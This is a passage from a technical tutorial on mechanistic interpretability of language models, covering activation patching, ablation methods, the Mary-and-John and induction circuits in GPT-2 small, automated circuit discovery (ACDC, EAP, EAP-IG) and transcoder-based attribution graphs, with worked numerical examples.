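Causal tracing is one form of activation patching, which copies activations between runs. It produces the second run by adding noise, which is a crude method. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that results depend heavily on the amount of noise. With slightly less than Meng and colleagues used, a model can sometimes still give the right answer. They recommend a contrastive pair, two prompts that differ only in the detail under study. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds states that depend on the landmark, while patching between English and Italian versions of the same prompt finds states that depend on the language.

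In the running example, the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt whose right answer is "John". Suppose that the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −2.0 on the corrupted one. The researcher now runs the corrupted prompt with one state from the clean run, and the logit difference rises to 1.5. The usual score is the fraction of the gap that the patch closes:

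$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1.5 - (-2.0)}{3.0 - (-2.0)} = \frac{3.5}{5} = 0.70$$

In terms of odds, the model went from favouring "John" by about 7 to 1 to favouring "Mary" by about 4.5 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 on the clean prompt. Scores for different states need not add up to 1, because several states can lie on the same route, so the 70% is not this state's share of the total effect. The residual stream at the last position after the last layer always scores exactly 1, since it determines the output.

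The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what patching can find. These two prompts are identical up to the comma, and activations in GPT-2 depend only on the current and earlier tokens. The activations at the first nine positions are therefore the same in both runs, and patching them changes nothing. These positions include the first "Mary", even though the model has to get the name from there on the clean prompt. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" would reveal states that respond to the repetition of a name. Changing all three names would reveal more of the states involved but show less about what each one does.

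### Restoring clean states and inserting corrupted ones

The example put a clean state into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. If the right answer returns, the clean state was sufficient to restore it. Noising instead puts a corrupted state into a clean run. If the right answer disappears, the clean state was necessary to maintain it.

These two tests can give very different results. Suppose two heads can each copy "Mary" to the last position, and one is enough. Restoring either head (denoising) brings back the answer, but corrupting either one (noising) does no damage because the other still works, so denoising is better at finding alternatives. Now suppose a later component needs inputs from both heads. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring just one does not bring it back, so noising is better at finding parts that work only together.

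Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the second situation with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If every word in the corrupted prompt is random, restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to bring back "Prize", because that output already reflects the clean computation before it, including the head's. Restoring the head's output is not enough, because the information about "Peace" is still missing. Someone who used only denoising would therefore find the neuron and miss the head.

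In these experiments, a state is "necessary" only in the sense that the behaviour fails on the tested prompts when the experimenter changes that state by noising and leaves everything else alone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises papers that go from "patching these components changes the behaviour" to "these components are the mechanism". The average output can change even if other routes would have worked equally well, and necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a specific input. The paper recommends running both tests as a practical step towards closing this gap.

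### What to put in place of a state

Ablation also replaces an activation, but to remove the information it carries. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which needs no second prompt. But zero has no special meaning in the model, and later layers may depend on a part of the activation that is nearly constant across inputs. Zeroing the activation can then cause damage by putting the model in a state it never otherwise encounters. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score answers by human preference, offers zero ablation for when no contrastive pair is available, with a warning about this problem.

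Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a dataset. This keeps whatever is common to all the inputs, so a head that copies names might still signal that a name comes next without indicating which one. The average may also be a value that never occurs in practice. Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value from a different input, which is the same operation as noising. This usually keeps the activation closer to the values it normally takes, but it also introduces information from the other input. If the correct answer for that input is "John", the ablated head may push the output toward "John" instead of becoming neutral.

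Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. Let $a$ be the strength of an activation along some direction on the clean prompt, $a'$ its strength on the partner prompt, and $v$ the value that the experimenter puts in. Their definition of the dose is equivalent to

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the clean value in place, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 substitutes the partner's value. If $a = 6$, $a' = 2$ and the dataset average is 5, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.5 and removes only half of the signal. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, well past the partner's −1. Two researchers could therefore ablate the same component, get quite different results and both be right about what they measured. The choice of ablation also affects the faithfulness scores of whole circuits.

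### When the rest of the model compensates

The harder problem is that other components may compensate for an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for a model to develop backups. Wang and colleagues had already found such behaviour in GPT-2 small. When they ablated the "name mover" heads, which copy "Mary" to the last position in the Mary and John task, other heads took over some of the copying.

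Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and other components make up 70% of the loss when a researcher removes it. The logit difference then falls by only 0.6, so the head looks less than a third as important as it was. Heimersheim and Nanda, who take the 70% figure from the Hydra effect paper, say that compensation is usually incomplete, so important components still tend to show up. This is more reassuring about the main components than about the backups, which may do almost nothing until another component fails.

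*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small by first removing the three main name movers, then ranking the remaining heads by how much their importance has grown. This method picked out the eight documented backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94. Ordinary ablation, which removes one head at a time, scored 0.60, only slightly better than chance. However, the method requires already knowing which main heads to remove.

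Ahmad and colleagues question whether compensation is a response to damage. If one head adds 2.0 in favour of "Mary" and a later head reads this signal and subtracts half of it, together they contribute 1.0. When a researcher ablates the first head, the later head has nothing to subtract, so the logit difference falls by 1.0 instead of 2.0. The later head looks like a backup, but it follows the same rule as before. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

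To test this, they varied the dose $\lambda$ on the neurons that carried most of the signal in a true-or-false task, and measured the contribution of later parts of the model. Their account predicts a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is the part's contribution when the dose is zero, and $\gamma$ is negative for a counterweight. A backup that switches on only after a failure should instead produce a flat stretch and then a rise. Across four models, 68 of the 81 directions they tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted intermediate doses fairly well. In the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. However, they had chosen the 81 directions because these promote or suppress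 words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights elsewhere could be quite different.

Compensation may take more than one form. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M, a small open model, one after another. Some later heads had been suppressing the token the model was about to predict, and this suppression faded almost to nothing, largely as the counterweight account predicts. Separate backup heads increased their contribution. They did not do so when the paper cut only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups, so whatever triggers the backups must reach them at least partly by another route.

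In some models, layers also counteract each other in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, a layer typically reversed part of what the previous layer had just added. When they doubled the previous layer's contribution, the reversal grew stronger. When they removed that contribution, the next layer often added something in the missing direction, although they caution that this may be a separate phenomenon. GPT-2 did not show the pattern, so the pattern cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads. In models that do show it, a patch at one layer may restore information that the next layer would normally remove.

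A large effect from ablating a component is good evidence that the component matters on the inputs tested, provided the replacement value was reasonable, but a small effect is much weaker evidence that it doesn't matter.

### From important states to connections

Patching every layer and position gives a researcher a map of the states that matter for a behaviour, but the map is not yet a circuit because it has no edges. Suppose the map for the Mary and John task highlights an early head A and a later head B. A might affect the answer only by sending information to B, or it might affect the answer directly while B reads A's output and amplifies it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components cannot distinguish these two arrangements. The map also does not establish that the highlighted states would be enough if the researcher ablated everything else, since each test changed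 one state and left the rest of the model running.

Path patching tests a connection. The researcher records A's output on the clean prompt, $a$, and on the corrupted prompt, $a'$. Because the residual stream is a sum, it is possible to change A's contribution to B's input alone:

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B - a + a'$$

Here $h_B$ is the stream that B reads in the clean run. Every other component still receives $a$. If the logit difference falls, information that differs between the prompts must travel from A to B and affect the answer through B. To distinguish the two arrangements, the researcher patches A's direct connection to the output, which changes the logit difference only if A has a direct effect. Meng and colleagues' earlier experiment, which froze the MLP layers, was a cruder test of the same kind because it blocked every route through those layers at once.

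A set of connections that restores the behaviour may be only part of a circuit, because denoising needs only a cross-section of it. In the imaginary "Nobel Peace" example, it is enough to restore the connection that brings "Nobel" to the attention head and the one that brings "Peace" to the neuron. The connection from the head to the neuron then works without being restored separately. But if the researcher corrupts everything outside the circuit, the whole circuit has to stay clean, which here means all three connections.

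*Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) recounts that interpretability research before 2022 mostly studied particular features or neurons. Wang and colleagues then used path patching to work out a whole circuit for the Mary and John task. They did much of this by hand, starting from the heads that affect the output directly and working backwards. For every pair of prompts, an exhaustive search would need at least one patched run for each of the 11,611 edges in GPT-2 small's graph. Attribution patching reduces the number of runs by estimating the effects from gradients.

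## Circuits: how the parts connect, and how they are found

Wang and colleagues give a precise test for whether a circuit, a subgraph of the model's computational graph, is responsible for a behaviour. They run the model with everything outside the circuit ablated and compare its logits with the intact model's. If the logits are close, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write this out for edges. In a run of the circuit, each node $v$ receives the input

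$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \bigl[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all edges into $v$, and $i_e$ is 1 if edge $e$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The vector $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. This is an ordinary run on the clean prompt if the circuit contains every edge, and a run on the corrupted prompt if it contains none. Hanna and colleagues describe a circuit as the smallest subgraph that still behaves like the whole model. By their count, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which is too many to check every subgraph, so researchers approximate the smallest one.

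By this definition, a circuit is relative to a set of prompts, a choice of nodes and an ablation method. For example, a graph whose nodes are attention heads can't show what single neurons do.

To explain a circuit, researchers need more than a list of its edges. They want to name the parts, say what each one does, and trace how information moves from one to the next. They first managed this for two simple behaviours in small models.

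### The induction circuit

In the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token, C is a good guess for the next token because it followed B earlier. Many transformers make this guess with two attention heads in different layers, a mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021.

The previous token head is in the earlier layer. It attends from each position to the previous one and copies information about the token there. At position 3, where the token is C, the residual stream now also records that the preceding token was B.

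The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5, where the token is B, its query matches keys at positions whose preceding token was B. Position 3 has such a key because the previous token head wrote information about B there. The induction head therefore attends to position 3, copies C to position 5 and raises the logit of C.

The crucial edge runs from the previous token head to the induction head's keys. If a researcher corrupts only that edge, the key at position 3 no longer indicates that B came before it, and the match fails. A single layer of attention could not use this method, because a head at position 5 could find the earlier B at position 2, but the stream at position 2 contains no information about what came next.

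Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate induction heads with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues with "Aunt". They also report that these heads emerge abruptly during training, just as the model's error drops sharply.

Wang and colleagues looked for such heads in GPT-2 small by feeding it 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Because the tokens were random, the repetition was the only useful clue to what came next. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 (layer 5, head 5 and layer 6, head 9, counting from zero) attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token and made it more likely as the next prediction. Both heads also play a part in the Mary and John task.

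### The indirect object identification circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues published for this task in 2022 contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the positions that matter are "Mary", the first "John", the word after it ("went"), the second "John" and the final "to".

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Role |
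|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came before "went" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals the repetition and where the first "John" is |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Signals the same things by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | Copies "Mary" and raises its logit |
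| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | varies | Takes over if the name movers fail |

At the second "John", the duplicate token and induction heads detect the repetition. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the final position, where it becomes part of the name movers' queries. As a result, the name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", which they copy.

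Wang and colleagues found these classes by working backwards from the output, and tested each one's role separately. To test the name movers, they calculated what a head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The most surprising finding was that the S-inhibition heads evidently pass on both the repeated name, "John", and its position, and that the position matters more. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. When the altered sentence used different names in the same pattern of repetition, the logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. When the sentence still repeated "John" but "Mary" and the first "John" had swapped places, the difference fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". A concept labelled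 "repeated name" would not reveal that later heads mostly use it as a pointer to an earlier position.

The induction heads' role was also surprising. On random tokens, they raise the logit of the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, which in this sentence would be "went". Here they mainly contribute the pointer. Knowing a head's role in one circuit therefore gives only a first guess at its role in another.

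Wang and colleagues could only speculate that the negative name movers help the model hedge its predictions, and they did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They also kept the MLP layers running when they tested the circuit. Removing any one MLP layer except the first had little effect on performance, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task, so the MLP layers do something that the circuit does not describe.

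Both circuits now matter mainly as history and as test cases. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and even GPT-2 medium, the next size up, seemed to solve the task in a more complicated way. Yao and Prakash describe a much larger-scale study, in which DeepMind researchers examined how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. They found that 45 of its 5,120 heads accounted for 80% of the logits of the answer letters. Some of these heads attended from the last position to the letter of the correct option. This explains how the letter reaches the output, but it reveals little about how the model chose that option, which happens earlier.

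### Two models with the same concepts

Two models could be identical up to layer 5 and always give the same outputs, but be wired differently in later layers. On the Mary and John sentence, a concept method applied at layer 5 would find the concepts "name that has occurred once" and "name that has occurred twice" in both models.

In the selecting model, a head in layer 7 reads the concept for repeated names and sends a signal to a head in layer 9. The layer-9 head then attends only to "Mary" and adds 3 to its logit. In the cancelling model, the layer-7 head copies both names and adds 3 to each of their logits. The layer-9 head reads the concept for repeated names itself and subtracts 3 from the logit for "John".

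A researcher now ablates one head at a time. The table shows how much these heads add to each name's logit, assuming that the layer-9 head in the selecting model splits its attention equally between the names when it gets no signal.

| | Selecting model | Cancelling model |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Mary 3, John 0: difference 3 | Mary 3, John 0: difference 3 |
| Layer-7 head ablated | Mary 1.5, John 1.5: difference 0 | Mary 0, John −3: difference 3 |
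| Layer-9 head ablated | Mary 0, John 0: difference 0 | Mary 3, John 3: difference 0 |

Ablating the layer-7 head distinguishes the selecting model from the cancelling one. Path patching would confirm the reason by showing that the edge from the layer-7 head to the layer-9 head carries the signal in the selecting model but has no effect in the cancelling one.

A concept method that also scored importance or steered the model at layer 5 would still not show where the difference between the two models comes from. If the later layers of both models turn every possible layer-5 activation into the same output, the gradients at layer 5 are the same, and so is the effect of any intervention there. If they agree only on the activations that real sentences produce, steering at layer 5 might reveal a difference, but not its source. Running the concept method again at layer 8 would be more useful. At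 the last position, the cancelling model would already represent both names, while the selecting model would represent something like "avoid John". That would be a good clue to the wiring, but the researcher would still have to intervene on the heads to confirm it.

The difference in wiring matters to an engineer who wants to shrink the model by deleting the layer-7 head. The selecting model would lose its ability to choose between the names. The cancelling model would still give "Mary" a higher probability than "John", although "Mary" would become less likely compared with other words.

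In real models, whose behaviour nobody has checked on every input, the wiring can also help researchers decide where to look for mistakes. Wang and colleagues reasoned that GPT-2 small depends on detecting a repeated name, so they added a sentence that also repeated the name that was the correct answer, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned "John", the name already repeated. But a concept labelled "repeated name" would have suggested the same test, and Wang and colleagues concede that one could have found these sentences without the circuit. The case for circuits is stronger when someone intends to change the model's parts.

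### Removing edges one at a time

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that researchers tended to choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure, decide what to count as a node, and then patch repeatedly to eliminate whatever didn't matter. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

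ACDC starts with the full graph $G$ and works backwards from the output. At each node, it goes through the incoming edges one by one:

1. Replace the edge's activation with its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges that the algorithm has already removed stay corrupted.
2. Run the model and measure how far its output probabilities now are from those of the intact model.
3. If this distance has grown by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.

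In symbols, if $H$ is the graph that remains so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the same graph without the edge, the edge goes if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the current divergence is 0.20. An edge is removed if its removal raises the divergence to 0.22, but kept if its removal raises it to 0.31. The threshold applies to each removal separately, so small increases can add up. Fifty removals that each raise the divergence by 0.02 would raise it by 1.0.

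The algorithm is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a removal. This is a problem when either of two heads can serve as the other's backup, because ACDC removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. The order of testing therefore decides which head ends up in the circuit.

For the Mary and John task, one run took eight minutes on a data-centre graphics card and kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. These nine were enough to perform the task, but they did not include the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC found those, though it also kept heads that are not in the published account. On another task, where GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

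ACDC's results depended heavily on its settings. At picking out the edges of the manual Mary and John circuit, it had an AUROC of 0.87 with KL divergence as the metric but only 0.59 with the logit difference. The manual circuit is an imperfect reference because some of its 1,041 edges probably do nothing. Wang and colleagues had described connections between classes of heads, and Conmy and colleagues turned these into edges by connecting every head in one class to every head in the next.

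ACDC also identifies only the connections in a circuit. A researcher still has to work out what each head does by looking at where it attends and testing what it outputs.

### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch, so it doesn't need a separate run for each edge as ACDC does. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies it to every edge in the graph and calls this method edge attribution patching (EAP).

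Let $L$ be a loss that rises as the behaviour gets worse, such as the negative of the logit difference. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt $s$. The formula multiplies the size of the change by how fast the loss responds to it. For example, suppose the activations have only two dimensions, the difference $z'_u - z_u$ is (1, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The score is then

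$$1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times (-0.2) = 0.3$$

Corrupting this edge should therefore raise the loss by about 0.3, which means that the logit difference should fall by about 0.3.

A forward pass on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every node. The edge scores are then calculated from these by multiplication. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs of prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute values. They ignore the sign because edges that work against the right answer, such as those from the negative name movers, are also part of how the model behaves.

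EAP's estimates can be poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the effects Syed and colleagues measured by real patching, and they tended to be about twice as large as the measured effects. Even so, EAP recovered the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did in two of three tasks. It only has to rank the important edges near the top, which is easier than estimating their effects accurately. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. This combination did better than EAP alone on the Python task.

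A more specific weakness of EAP is that the gradient may be close to zero at the clean prompt even though the full change has a large effect. This happens when a small change makes no difference to the loss but a bigger one does. Hanna and colleagues therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients, an existing technique for input attribution. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

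$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\bigl(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\bigr)}{\partial z_v}$$

Without a subscript, $z$ and $z'$ are the initial vectors of all the tokens in the clean and corrupted prompts. The method runs the model on $m$ blends of the two, with $m = 5$ in the experiments. Suppose the activation changes by 2, and the gradients at the five blends, from mostly corrupted to fully clean, are 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0. EAP uses only the gradient on the clean prompt, so its score is 0. The average of all five gradients is 0.2, so the EAP-IG score is $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$.

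EAP-IG can also use losses that EAP cannot, such as the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched model. This divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing is patched, so its gradient there is zero and EAP would score every edge zero. The gradient on EAP-IG's blended inputs is generally not zero. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's, though circuits based on real patching sometimes did better than both.

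The formulas look different in some later work. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reverses the sign of the activation difference and describes EAP-IG as blending activations at the edge, whereas Hanna and colleagues blend the token vectors at the input. Reversing the sign doesn't change a ranking by absolute value, but blending at a different place can change the scores.

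For one batch of prompt pairs in GPT-2 small, with 32,491 edges, the costs are roughly as follows:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge separately | about 32,500 | 0 |
| ACDC | about 32,500 | 0 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 6 | 5 |

ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of runs grows with the number of edges, which is roughly proportional to the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues incorrectly describe this growth as exponential. Even so, ACDC takes far too much compute for a large model, where each run also takes longer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, says that attribution patching reduces the need for human supervision. This is true of the search, but people still have to choose the prompts beforehand and interpret the heads afterwards.

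### When there is no second prompt

EAP multiplies a gradient by the difference between two activations, so without a corrupted prompt there is nothing to multiply. ACDC needs one for its replacement values. It could use zeros instead, but when Conmy and colleagues tried this on the Mary and John task, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.54, which is hardly better than guessing. (On two tiny models that researchers had built to run a known program, zeros worked perfectly.)

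The second prompt also determines which part of the behavior the circuit explains, because the circuit excludes edges that carry the same information in both runs, such as the prediction that a name comes next.

Good pairs are easy to make for sentences built from templates. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are one token long, so that every word had the same position in each version of a template. It is much less clear what the corrupted version of a customer complaint or a news story should be. Seth and colleagues consider this uncertainty the main practical reason circuit discovery has largely stayed with a few standard tasks. Eleven of the 13 discovery methods in their library, CircuitKIT, need pairs.

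The other two need only clean inputs. One is IBCircuit, which gives each component an adjustable weight in a mask and trains these weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IB}}$$

The first term penalises the masked model for doing the task badly. The second is an information bottleneck, which penalises the model for letting too much information through. Components the task doesn't need lose their weight, and the rest form the circuit. The objective doesn't involve another prompt, but the method needs a separate training run for every task, with 1,000 passes through the data by default.

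CD-T, a form of contextual decomposition, needs no training and no gradients. It splits an activation into a part that comes from the component under study, $r$, and everything else, $q$. It then tracks both through the rest of the model to see how much of the relevant part reaches the output. For any step that multiplies by a matrix, this is exact:

$$W(r + q) = Wr + Wq$$

At a nonlinear step, the output is not the sum of what each part would give alone, so the method needs a rule for dividing the output among the parts. Different rules can give different circuits. CircuitKIT's version relies on approximations for some operations in newer models.

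Both methods give a less focused result than a pair does. If the model only has to keep predicting "Mary", the circuit will probably include components that make any name likely, as well as those that choose between the two names. That may be acceptable for someone who has a thousand real complaints and no way to write a counterpart for each.

### Beyond the next token

Most circuits explain a single predicted token. In 2026, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* still chose the Mary and John task partly because a one-token answer makes success easy to score. Longer answers are also harder to compare between runs, because a language model writes them by adding each new token to its input and running again. Once it has written "Mary" after the clean prompt and "John" after the corrupted one, the two runs contain different text, and their positions may no longer match.

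A researcher can get round this by fixing the answer in advance and measuring how likely the model finds it as a whole:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the answer. EAP can use this loss as easily as any other. But it produces one circuit for the whole answer, which mixes the heads that produced the name with those that later produced a full stop. The circuit also explains why the model assigns the text a high probability, which isn't quite the same as explaining how the model generated it.

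Yao and Prakash describe a 2024 study that came closer to explaining an answer with several steps. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a tree to a given goal, and it got 99.7% of 15,000 new trees right. Its attention heads traced the path back from the goal towards the root, one edge per layer, so the model could work out several later steps before writing the next one. However, the model was tiny and had learned only this task, and Prakash notes that the experiments did not test the whole mechanism together, only separate pieces of it.

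More recently, CircuitKIT has made it easier to study a wider range of tasks. It can turn a user's question-and-answer tables, multiple-choice tests or classification data into prompts for circuit discovery, and can generate the corrupted prompt in each pair from a template. Its contrastive methods still look for whatever changes the output between two versions of a prompt, which suits a choice between options better than a paragraph of free text. To explain why a chat model wrote a particular paragraph, a user has to choose which tokens to explain and look for a circuit for each one.

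## Feature circuits and attribution graphs: concepts as the parts of a circuit

Attention heads and MLP layers are easy to locate but hard to describe. GPT-2 small's induction heads, for example, do one job on random tokens and another in the Mary and John circuit. Concepts come with readable labels but without connections to one another. Since 2024, researchers have combined labels and connections by building circuits whose nodes are learned features.

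In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) build circuits from SAE features. They use gradients to estimate how much each feature affects later features and the output, much as attribution patching does for heads, and keep the features and links with the largest effects. They prefer features because circuits of heads or neurons are too hard to interpret for many practical uses.

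Their main application is SHIFT, a method for repairing a classifier that relies on the wrong information. Suppose a classifier should recognise people's professions from their biographies but partly relies on their gender. A person reads through the features in its circuit and ablates those they judge irrelevant to the task. The repaired classifier generalises better. However, SHIFT uses only the circuit's nodes, not its edges, so a concept method with sufficiently reliable importance scores could presumably supply the same list of features.

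### Following a feature through an MLP layer

SAE features are hard to connect when an MLP layer lies between them. Suppose one neuron in that layer outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(s + r - 3)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, $s$ is what the earlier feature contributes and $r$ is what everything else contributes. Let $s = 2$. If $r = 0$, the neuron's output is zero with or without the feature. If $r = 2$, removing the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, and if $r = 5$, from 4 to 2. The strength of the connection therefore depends on the context, and a feature usually acts through many neurons at once. A gradient measures that strength only near one particular input.

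A transcoder avoids this by replacing the neurons. It has the same overall form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, which depends on how strongly the input $x$ points along the feature's encoder direction $e_i$. The decoder direction $d_i$ is what the feature adds to the residual stream when it is active. If a feature $s$ in one layer writes to the stream and a feature $t$ in a later layer reads from it at the same position, the direct contribution of $s$ to the input of $t$ is

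$$f_s(x)\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

The first factor depends on the text, but the second is fixed, and a researcher can calculate it from the transcoders' weights. This separation is the main motivation for *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which aims to describe circuits through MLP layers in a way that holds for all inputs.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes SAEs, which are meant to compress activations, from transcoders, which are meant to model what a component does. It found that skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output, offered a better trade-off than SAEs between making features readable and preserving the model's predictions.

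### Features that write to many layers

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP layer. If several layers in a row strengthen the same pattern, each layer's transcoder needs its own feature for it, so the circuit contains a long chain of near-duplicates. In an example from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), per-layer transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a path through seven features that all represented Copenhagen.

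Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder to avoid such chains. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

The vector $x^\ell$ is the residual stream that layer $\ell$'s features take as input, and $a^\ell$ contains their activations. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The second equation predicts the MLP output of layer $\ell$ from the active features of that layer and all earlier ones. Training minimises the prediction error summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

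With this architecture, the seven Copenhagen features were replaced by features in layer 1 alone. On one example prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. The graphs are easier to read, but their structure differs from the model's, because no MLP layer in the original model can write directly into the output of a later one.

### Building an attribution graph

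An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one output token on one prompt, whereas the circuits found by ACDC or EAP describe a behaviour across many prompts.

**Replace the MLP layers.** Ameisen and colleagues substitute the transcoder's predictions for the model's MLP outputs and call the result a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, their largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. The replacement model's most likely next token was the same as the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. (They chose prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so very easy predictions did not inflate the figure.)

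A replacement model that agrees with the original half the time isn't good enough to explain a particular answer. The researchers therefore run the original model on the prompt and record every attention pattern, the numbers that layer normalisation divides by, and the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They hold the first two fixed and add the differences back in as "error nodes". The corrected model, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. This match isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the same correction would produce it with any transcoder, however bad.

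**Calculate the edges.** With the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds that decide whether each feature is active. Between features, everything is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \bigl(d_s^{\,\ell}\bigr)^\top J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t$$

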